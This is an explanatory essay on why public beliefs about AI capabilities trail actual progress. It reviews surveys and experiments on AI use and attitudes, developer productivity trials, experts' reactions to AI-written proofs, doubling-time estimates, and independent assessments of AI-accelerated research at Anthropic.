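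Party cues may be stronger. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*, showed 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes telling them that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposing position. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but it didn't stop the arguments from working. By this logic, a Republican who read Amodei's essay and then heard Trump reject a slowdown would be influenced by both. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI. If the parties take clear and opposite sides, Zaller's model predicts that their most attentive supporters will move apart, even if they all hear the same warnings from the same labs.

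## Does using AI change what people believe about it?

Young Americans who use AI regularly are less worried about its effect on their careers than those who have never tried it. In September 2025, American University's Sine Institute interviewed 1,214 people aged 18 to 34. Among regular AI users, 44% expected AI to limit their future job opportunities, compared with 71% of those who had never tried it, according to Axios' *AI users see brighter job futures, study says*. The Sine Institute didn't determine whether using AI caused this difference, and people who expect AI to hurt their careers may simply avoid it. If use does change attitudes, people could learn about AI without much help from executives or columnists, and a good free product might change more minds than an essay with 80 million views.

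Other surveys find a gap in the opposite direction. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. On average, workers who used generative AI on the job put their chance of losing that job to AI within two years at 25%, while other workers put theirs at 18%. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that the share of jobs American AI users expect AI to replace is about 5 percentage points higher than the share non-users expect, but it found no such pattern in Japan. These surveys asked different questions, so all of them could be right. A young accountant might expect AI to take over her current job and still think that her skill with AI will get her a better one.

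### Splitting a 20-point gap

The effect of using AI on a person's belief is the difference between what she believes after using it and what she would have believed at the same moment if she hadn't:

effect of use = belief with use − belief without use

Nobody can observe both beliefs in the same person. A poll records the first for users and the second for non-users, so the gap it finds has two parts:

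gap = effect of use on the users + difference that would have existed anyway

The selection effect is the difference in belief between users and non-users that would exist even if using AI changed nobody's mind. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people, half of them technology enthusiasts, whether an AI agent can do a day of a skilled programmer's work. If nobody had ever used an agent, 60% of the enthusiasts and 30% of the others would say yes. Using an agent makes people in both groups eight percentage points more likely to say yes, but enthusiasts are more likely to have used one, so the gap between users and non-users is larger than eight points.

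| | Users | Users who say yes | Non-users | Non-users who say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 350 | 68% | 150 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 150 | 38% | 350 | 30% |
| Total | 500 | 59% | 500 | 39% |

The poll shows a gap of 20 points. But 51% of the users would have said yes if they had never used an agent, because most of them are enthusiasts. So 12 of the 20 points are a selection effect, and the other eight come from use. The poll would show the same gap if the selection effect were 28 points and use lowered belief by eight.

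A pollster who knew which respondents were enthusiasts could recover the eight points by comparing enthusiasts only with each other. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, tried something similar with a Pew survey of employed Americans. Many people expect AI to have a major impact on workers in general but not on themselves. Ford found that heavy AI users were more likely than light users to extend their expectation about workers to themselves, at a rate of about 0.51 compared with 0.41. The difference remained after he weighted the light users to match the heavy users on age, income, education, industry and other traits.

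That rules out some explanations, but Ford couldn't match people on traits that Pew hadn't recorded, such as curiosity about technology. The survey dates from December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so people who said they used AI "almost constantly" were probably thinking of older products, such as voice assistants and recommendation systems.

An experiment that randomly assigns AI use controls for both recorded and unrecorded traits, because each group will have about the same share of AI enthusiasts.

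### Liking, fear and policy

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age. The researchers randomly assigned 504 people to do three tasks with ChatGPT's help and 537 to do them without it. The tasks were improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complex passage. The typical participant finished the whole survey in 28 minutes.

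The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. Perceived job risk did not change on average. These results contradicted the researchers' predictions that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI and more afraid of losing their jobs.

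The results differed between women and men. Among women, 13% of those in the group without ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 7% in the ChatGPT group. Among men, the figures were 8% and 10%. An hour of practice might reassure people who had expected to find the technology baffling, but make others notice how easily a colleague could overtake them.

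People who had used ChatGPT were also more supportive of government-provided training and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and his co-authors suggest that users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't. They had not registered this explanation in advance, so it needs a new test.

All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although only 30% used them every week and 23% never used them. The experiment may therefore understate how much a first encounter changes people. It also left out anyone not curious enough to open an account, which was most of the British public at the time.

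Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, found a narrower effect. In April 2023, some of their 220 participants had a short conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot and the rest did not. The conversation made people fear that chatbot less and enjoy it more. It also reduced fear of AI in medicine, but did not change fear of more abstract uses or hope about what AI could do for society.

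Haslberger's participants changed their general views of AI, while Schmidt's mostly didn't. Haslberger's British participants had used ChatGPT for realistic work, which may have taught them more than Schmidt's participants learned from a chat. Schmidt and colleagues may also have had too few participants to detect a change. If they split them evenly between groups, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38 standard deviations, and they could easily have missed a smaller one.

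Using AI can also make people prefer it. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. However, they chose immediately afterwards, when the experience was still fresh.

Over longer periods, people may come to like AI less even as they keep using it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 users for more than a year. They came to describe themselves as more dependent on AI, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. The study had no comparison group of non-users, so a year of news or boredom with the subject could explain these changes. Studies that follow people over time are still valuable because they are rare. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracked attitudes at Ulster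 University from 2024 to 2026, notes that most studies of AI perceptions in higher education collect data only once.

Contact with AI does not always change policy views. In February 2023, researchers began a field experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs. The last of its three survey waves was completed by 1,502 workers. The researchers told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their next job and others that a member of staff had. Within each group, some got the better-paid job they wanted and others did not.

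Workers who thought an algorithm had chosen for them were less satisfied and put in less effort. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked whether they supported the use of algorithms in decisions about parole, food stamps, police patrols and other public matters. Neither the algorithm nor the outcome of its decision affected their answers, although reading experts' comments about AI did. The workers had only received a decision they believed came from an algorithm. They had not used AI or seen what it could do, so the result is weak evidence of what people learn from using a chatbot.

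### Does more use bring more fear?

Hartley and colleagues found that workers who used AI more were more afraid of losing their jobs to it. Ten extra hours of use per week was associated with a 3.2-point increase in the estimated chance of job loss, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. The researchers suggest that workers learn from watching AI do the central parts of their jobs. The more fearful half of users used it more for programming, mathematics and technology design, while the less fearful half used it more for writing.

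This is plausible, but the fear could also have come first. A programmer who reads about layoffs may start using AI more to make herself harder to replace. Jobs within a broad occupation also differ, and people whose work suits AI best may both use it more and have more to fear from it.

The slope is also too shallow to explain the whole gap between users and non-users. The median user spent five hours a week with AI, which corresponds to an increase of about 1.6 points, but the gap was seven points. The rest could come from selection, or from beliefs changing a lot at first use and little with further hours.

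These fears don't directly measure what workers think AI can do, because losing a job also depends on managers, customers and the law. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. The workers may have judged the technology correctly even if they misjudged how their employers would respond to it.

### Evidence on capability beliefs

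Most research on hands-on use measures whether people like AI, fear it or want to restrict it. Of the randomised experiments above, only Schmidt's bears directly on beliefs about what AI can do. After talking to the GPT-3.5 chatbot, people had a more critical and realistic view of its abilities. Their fear could fall along with their opinion of its competence, because people who have watched a chatbot get basic facts wrong may find it less threatening.

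That result concerns a chatbot that is now more than three years out of date, so we can't infer from it whether someone who tried a current agent would also come away with a lower opinion. Whether opinions rise or fall probably depends on what people expected and how good the system is. Trying a weak chatbot should lower the opinions of people who expected too much, and trying an excellent agent should raise those of people who expected too little. Both changes would be learning, so a researcher should measure whether beliefs became more accurate as well as whether they rose.

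In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had student teams write one-page research proposals, some with AI and some without. After the project, the 19 people in the AI condition rated AI as more helpful and more capable of improving their research than they had expected. But it had sped up their work less than they had expected, and they were slightly less confident about using it in research.

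Human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals only 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students may have found AI helpful for reasons that didn't show in the finished proposals. But there were only 19 of them, and the researchers compared their answers before and after, not with the other teams' answers, so some of the change could have come from learning how to write a proposal.

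*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how such changes can mislead. This field experiment tested ways of training people to work with the AI assistant Copilot, and it measured their beliefs after the first task and again after the second. Training had no significant effect on any of the measured beliefs once the researchers adjusted for the trained group's unusually low ratings in the first measurement, which was taken after the experiment had started. Without that adjustment, training seemed to improve beliefs, probably because the low ratings were returning to normal.

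Researchers have barely started to study this question for agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 students who were new to OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands on a user's computer. It examined when they trusted the agent and how much control they wanted to keep. Twenty people would be enough to find common mistakes and worries but far too few to measure a moderate change in what people think agents can do.

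Polls suggest that casual use teaches people little about how AI works. Regular users were no better than others at choosing the right description of how a chatbot produces its answers, and people who did well on Bryson Gillette's quiz used AI about as often as everyone else. One reason may be that people generalise from AI's successes and failures as they would from a person's, a tendency that *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found in experiments.

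### What programmers learn from daily use

Heavy users probably learn more about what AI can do than someone who chats with a bot for ten minutes. Programmers are a good group for testing this because researchers can compare how much they think AI helps them with how long their work takes.

In the METR trial that critics of Shumer's essay cited, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed AI on 136 tasks and forbade it on the other 110. The developers forecast how much time AI would save them, then estimated after the experiment how much it had saved. Outside experts also made forecasts.

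| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers' forecast was 43 percentage points from the measured result. After using AI throughout the experiment, they were only four points closer and still thought it had made them faster. They knew their work well, since the tasks they expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.64 when AI was allowed). But they couldn't see how long each task would have taken the other way, with or without AI. Pollsters have the same problem when they try to tell whether using AI changed someone's mind, because they can't see what that person would have believed otherwise.

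Users can also underrate AI's help. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Developers in the Copilot trial finished a standard, self-contained task 56% faster with AI, but estimated a gain of about 35%. So experience doesn't reliably make people too optimistic or too pessimistic. Both trials measured beliefs about the user's own speed. Those are closer to beliefs about AI's capabilities than liking or fearing AI is, but they still depend on how well the person uses the tool.

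METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original trial took 18% less time when they could use AI tools from late 2025, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI could have slowed developers down. METR believes the true gains could be much higher, because the developers who benefited most had become hard to recruit. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more of them were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

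A programmer who refuses paid work because he would have to do some of it without AI presumably values AI a lot. He could still be wrong about how much time it saves him, and he might just find the work more pleasant with it.

By spring 2026, heavy users thought AI's contribution had grown quickly. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the respondents' median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. Their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people impressed by the latest tools may remember the old ones as worse than they seemed at the time.

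METR's own staff reported the smallest gains from AI of any subgroup it examined. METR suspects that its staff had its earlier findings in mind and so distrusted their own impressions. If so, people who use AI constantly can still change their estimates of it after learning how other users misjudged it.

### Why two experts drew different conclusions

Even experts who use AI and follow its results closely can disagree about what it will do next. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow are complexity theorists, who study how many steps a computer needs to solve different kinds of problem. The biggest open question in their field, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data could quickly check a proposed list, but nobody knows a way to find such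 a group that is much faster than trying every possible one. Most theorists think no fast method exists, which is written P ≠ NP.

Aaronson and Fortnow had both worked with AI before its big results of 2026. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson described correcting GPT-5's mistakes until it produced something useful, much as he would with a graduate student or colleague. He thought AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole good paper. In December, Fortnow (2025) announced that he had got AI to write a paper and that it "felt like working with a grad student."

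On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, cannot be computed for large tables with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, said the proof had raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. His confidence had been 97% until AI refuted a related conjecture. The increase is small because he was already nearly certain. His odds rose from 19:1 to 24:1, so he treated the proof as only modest evidence that P ≠ NP.

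Aaronson changed his mind much more about how soon somebody might prove P ≠ NP. The next day, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". OpenAI had just released a proof of the exact exponent for matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the number of steps grows as the matrices get larger. Part of the proof was a lower bound, meaning that no method could do better. P ≠ NP would also be a lower bound, and Aaronson had never expected the matrix multiplication bound to be much easier to prove. Now that AI had proved it, he had less reason to think that a proof of P ≠ NP was out of reach.

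Fortnow accepted the VP ≠ VNP result and called it the most important in complexity theory that year, at least for now. But in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), he wrote that he still believes that P ≠ NP and that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine".

Fortnow's reason is that the new proof covers methods that use only addition and multiplication, which could be much weaker than ordinary computer programs. To prove P ≠ NP, someone would have to show that every possible efficient program fails, including every neural network of reasonable size, and he sees no good way to do this. He compares setting language models to work on it to getting a crowd of cavemen to reach the moon.

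They agree about what AI has done and that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how much harder the remaining problem is. Bayes' rule can describe this kind of disagreement. Two theorists might both start with a 10% chance that AI will prove P ≠ NP within five years. The first thinks the recent results were six times as likely if such a proof is within reach as if it isn't, and moves to 40%. The second thinks they were only 1.2 times as likely, and moves to 12%. Unlike Ana and Ben, these two started from the same estimate and differ over the weight of the evidence, and more time spent with AI might not bring their estimates closer.

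Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow gave a forecast that is easy to score. Aaronson's "not far" has no deadline. A proof could show at any time that Fortnow was wrong, but it would take decades to show that he was right.

Their colleague Bill Gasarch, who writes the *Computational Complexity* blog with Fortnow, made a more specific prediction. In January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in the field, in 10 to 20 years. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, admitted that it had taken seven months. Before OpenAI settled the matrix multiplication question, he had wondered whether somebody would improve on its previous result or progress would stall for a while. He had never considered that anyone might prove no improvement was possible. People can follow AI closely and update their estimates often, but still miss an outcome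 because it never occurred to them.

### A trial that would settle the question

A good trial would start with several thousand adults who had never used an AI agent. This would avoid METR's recruitment problem, because participants wouldn't have to give up a tool they relied on. Before assigning them to groups, the researchers would ask them which of perhaps 30 tasks current AI can do at a stated success rate. Some would be tasks that AI reliably fails, so nobody could score well just by being optimistic. Participants would also give probabilities for what AI will be able to do within a year.

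The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four groups. The first would get one of the best available agents, some training, and pay for using it several hours a week on their own work. The second would get the same, but with a free chatbot instead of the agent. The third would watch recordings of the agent succeeding and failing, without using it. The fourth would get nothing until the end, when everyone would get the agent. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the quality of the product matters, and comparing the first and third would show whether people have to use an agent themselves or can learn as much by watching.

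Everyone would answer the questions again after one, three and six months, in a survey with no obvious connection to the trial. The researchers would update the correct answers each time, because AI would have improved. They would ask separately whether people like AI, whether they fear it and what policies they support. They would also ask about tasks outside each person's line of work. If an accountant who used the agent became better at judging what it can do in accounting but not in law or programming, using AI would be a slow way for the public to learn about AI in general.

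The trial would have to be large. Suppose about half of people would answer a question correctly without using an agent, and using one raises that share by five points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group. But some people wouldn't use the agent they were given, and some in the waiting group would get one elsewhere. If the share who used an agent differed by only 50 points between the groups, the expected difference in correct answers would fall to 2.5 points, and each group would need about 6,300 people. The researchers could then estimate the effect of use by dividing the difference in answers by the difference in use (2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5 points). Comparing only the people who followed instructions would reintroduce the selection effect.

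An inexpensive addition to the trial would test whether beliefs spread. Before the trial, each participant would name two friends, and the researchers would ask those friends the same questions at the start and after six months. If the friends of people with agents learned more about what AI can do than the friends of people in the waiting group, the participants probably passed on what they learned.

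## Why does public perception trail what AI can do?

The simplest explanation for why public beliefs trail AI's abilities, given in Shumer's essay, is that many people still judge AI by older systems. There are at least five others, and only some imply that the public will eventually catch up.

### Old models and old impressions

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy argued that many people had tried ChatGPT's free version at some point in the previous year and let it influence their view of AI too much. He said they were laughing at clips of the voice mode failing a question about a car wash. Meanwhile, he wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's best paid coding model could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base, or find and exploit security flaws.

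Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, points out that the voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model. When asked how recent its knowledge is, it answers April 2024. Most people would expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to, so a person who first talked to it in April 2026 had no reason to suspect that the technology was about two years old.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If an ability doubles every *d* months, and the system behind someone's impression is *a* months old, the ability has doubled *a*/*d* times since, so

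perceived ability ÷ actual ability = 2^(−a/d)

| Age of the system behind the impression | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 59% | 55% |
| 6 months | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| 12 months | 25% | 13% | 9% |
| 24 months | 6% | 2% | 1% |

If AI capability doubles every six months, an impression formed a year ago reflects a quarter of the current level, and if it doubles every four months, an eighth. METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time for its time horizon is close to six months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, but warns that this rate may be an artefact of METR's coding tasks.

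"Ability" in this formula must be a quantity that doubles, such as the time horizon. A model with four times the time horizon isn't four times as good at writing a birthday speech. The formula also assumes that people never extrapolate. Someone who knows the trend and knows that her impression is a year old can multiply the ability she remembers by four.

Few people know the trend in AI capabilities, and those who do can still underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, the best model METR had measured had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March the estimate for a newer model was about 12 hours. The increase from five hours was more than half of the doublings Cotra had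 expected for the whole year, although the uncertainty in the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

An accurate impression of AI can also become outdated suddenly. In October 2025 Karpathy said that coding agents had been no net help on one of his projects. In February he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A programmer who rejected agents after a serious trial in November would have had an outdated view of them about a month later.

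Most people have never tried the systems that impressed Karpathy. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported that ChatGPT had over 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about 6%. It gave no count of people running coding agents, but called them "a fraction of that fraction". Those figures leave out other companies' customers, but agents seem to be rare even among people who would have a use for them. Of 1,260 social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81% had tried chatbots in their research, often for writing code, but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

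### Progress where few people look

According to Karpathy, better access wouldn't be enough for public perception to catch up. People can pay $200 a month for the best model and notice little change if they use it for searching, writing and advice, because the largest gains have come in technical work such as programming, mathematics and research.

Part of the reason is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when the score is automatic and reliable, as it can be for code but not for a letter of condolence. In November 2025, Karpathy wrote that for a task to suit this kind of training, the model must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. He also thinks money plays a part, because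 businesses pay a lot for programming and AI companies therefore assign more staff to it.

Everyday tasks such as searches and emails provide little evidence of progress, because older models could already do many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model able to do a day of a programmer's work writes an acceptable email 97% of the time, and a weaker model does so 95% of the time. A user who thinks there is a 20% chance that her model can do the programmer's work should raise that estimate only to about 24% after seeing ten acceptable emails in a row. If she instead saw it complete one real programming job, which the stronger model would do 80% of the time and the weaker one 20%, she should raise her estimate to 50%.

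This may be why using AI for everyday tasks seems to teach people so little about it. A person could use the newest model every day, have no outdated impressions, and still not learn what a programmer can do with it. News about AI's mathematical proofs reaches the public, but most readers can't tell how hard the problems were.

### One silly mistake

If a student can't add fractions, her teacher can safely assume that she can't do calculus. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux of Harvard tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. For *Human Learning about AI Performance*, they gave 414 questions from an international school mathematics test to people online and to ChatGPT. The people got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a question barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

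In December 2023, researchers showed 911 people ten questions each and asked how likely ChatGPT was to have answered each one correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. The average answer was 80%, which almost exactly matched ChatGPT's actual score. But people gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They expected questions that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, and as a result their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. When a separate group made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, they explained 39% of the variation.

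Dreyfuss and Raux then showed people one more of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to reconsider their prediction for a different, hard question. People lowered their estimates more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy question than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard question than an easy one.

Someone who reasons this way would think much less of AI after seeing a clip of the car-wash mistake. Suppose Dora thinks AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI would solve a certain hard problem 80% of the time and fail an easy question 1% of the time. A weak AI would solve the hard problem 20% of the time and fail the easy question 10% of the time. Dora so far gives AI a 50% chance of solving the hard problem, but after seeing it fail the easy question, she should lower that to about 25%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she assumes that silly mistakes reveal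 general weakness, which is true of people but was false of ChatGPT.

Fewer than a quarter of the participants had ever used ChatGPT, and models have changed greatly since 2023, so the experiment needs repeating. Participants expected too little of AI on hard questions and too much on easy ones, so the results don't show that people underestimate AI in general. Since most news of AI's progress concerns hard problems, their way of reasoning could make people slow to recognize that progress, but too ready to trust a chatbot with simple sums.

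Other experiments found similar errors. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't, and they tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people overestimate how closely AI's choices resemble human ones. AI experts probably make similar mistakes, according to *Position* (2024), a paper that criticises exaggerated claims about general intelligence. An expert who watches AI prove a theorem may assume too quickly that it has the other skills needed to run a mathematics department.

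Dreyfuss and Raux also modeled a company that reasons this way while AI steadily improves. The company can use AI for an easy task, a hard task or both. Once it decides that AI beats its workers at one task, it infers that AI must beat them at the other. It therefore adopts AI later than it should and then uses it too widely. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that the same mistake could make someone dismiss AI for years and overrate it soon afterwards.

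### Evidence that outsiders can't see

AI companies work with new models for weeks before releasing them and see early results from future models months in advance, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Some models never reach the public. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, describes an unreleased system that Anthropic called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, which only a few trusted organisations could use.

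Insiders can also run the same model on a much larger scale. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), guessed that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as ordinary customers do.

Based on the table above, a three-month delay would leave public perception at 55% to 71% of the actual level. Secrecy alone therefore can't explain why some people are years behind. Secrecy has a bigger effect on beliefs about how fast AI is improving, because the latest models are the best evidence of a recent change in pace.

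The main example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

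The publishable part of the case depends mostly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

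An outsider who looked only at released models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the released models' scores fit an unchanged pace apart from one sudden jump at Mythos, but that the scores of internal models rule this out. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, another well-informed researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

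Most of the strongest evidence is still secret. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. Insiders had better evidence than the public, but METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

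Anthropic had also told the public less than it knew. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but thought Anthropic's early warning threshold might already have been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

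The news then lost detail on its way to the public. The summary of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year", but left out the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. A reader who saw only that line would have been right that development was accelerating, but far too certain about how much.

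### Waiting for someone to check

People also have good reason to believe only part of what AI companies tell them. According to Axios, when the companies say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people look at their own experience and wonder why the companies are so excited. When they warn that future AI could be catastrophic, people ask why the companies are racing to build it.

Specialists discount company evidence as well. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how its staff used AI provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing was problematic. In previous research, METR had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

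A careful member of the public might therefore ignore the companies and wait for an independent check, which is sensible but takes time. Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If abilities double every four months, they nearly doubled in that time. Readers still couldn't examine the redacted evidence, so they had to decide whether to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report either, so this conclusion relied partly on trust in colleagues.

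Checking what AI can do is becoming harder, even for models that anyone can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason, according to Cotra, is that METR has few very long tasks and the best models can now do most of the tasks it has. METR therefore struggles to tell a very good model from an even better one.

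### Who hears first

Some people outside the companies hear about new technology long before others. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that as the media report more on a subject, people of higher social status learn about it faster than people of lower status. More news therefore tends to widen the gap between them, even if both groups learn more. Researchers call this the knowledge gap hypothesis.

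Tichenor and colleagues used education as their measure of status and suggested five reasons for the difference. Educated people tend to read better, already know more about the subject, and have more acquaintances to discuss it with. They also seek out more news about it and remember more of what they read. Finally, newspapers carried most science news at the time and were aimed at educated readers.

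Their best example is a belief about what a technology could do. Polls between 1949 and 1965 asked Americans whether people would reach the Moon, in most years specifying within twenty years. The share who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, but reached just 38% among those with only a grade-school education. Astronauts landed in 1969, at the end of the twenty years specified in the 1949 question, so most people at every level of education had started out too sceptical. The best educated corrected themselves soonest.

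These polls didn't measure what anyone had read, and the college-educated group had become younger by 1965. A newspaper strike in 1959 gives some evidence that news widens the gap. In a town whose papers were on strike, college-educated residents got 0.44 more answers right than high-school-educated ones on an 11-question quiz about current events. In a nearby town with its usual newspapers, the difference was 1.08. But nobody had tested residents of either town before the strike, and the towns differed in wealth and industry.

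Tichenor and colleagues also had 600 adults in Minneapolis and St Paul read science articles and describe their content. Education tended to be more closely related to understanding when the topic had often been on the front page. Most of these differences were small, but they fit the idea that people learn more easily about subjects they already know something about.

AI news seems likely to have a similar effect. A claim about agents makes more sense to a reader who already knows what a benchmark is. Awareness of AI has grown fastest among young people, who had already heard the most about it, so familiarity with technology may now matter more than years of schooling. People can also learn from a chatbot without reading a newspaper, a possibility Tichenor and colleagues had no need to consider. The hypothesis explains differences within the public better than it explains why the public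 as a whole trails the people who build AI.

### Is the public behind at all?

The word "lag" suggests that insiders are right and that everyone else will agree with them later. There are several reasons to doubt this.

People may be judging AI's usefulness in their own lives correctly. An office manager may find AI less useful than a programmer does, and both can be right about their own work. The manager would be wrong to conclude that AI is just as limited everywhere else. She may also underestimate AI's use in her own job if she has never used an agent and doesn't know which of her tasks it could do.

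Others may accept what AI can do but doubt its effects. Someone can believe that an agent completes half of all 12-hour programming tasks and still expect companies, courts and hospitals to change slowly. The evidence on jobs so far gives this view some support. Such people disagree with insiders about institutions, which insiders may have no special knowledge of. A poll about jobs would make them look out of date even if they could pass a quiz on current AI abilities.

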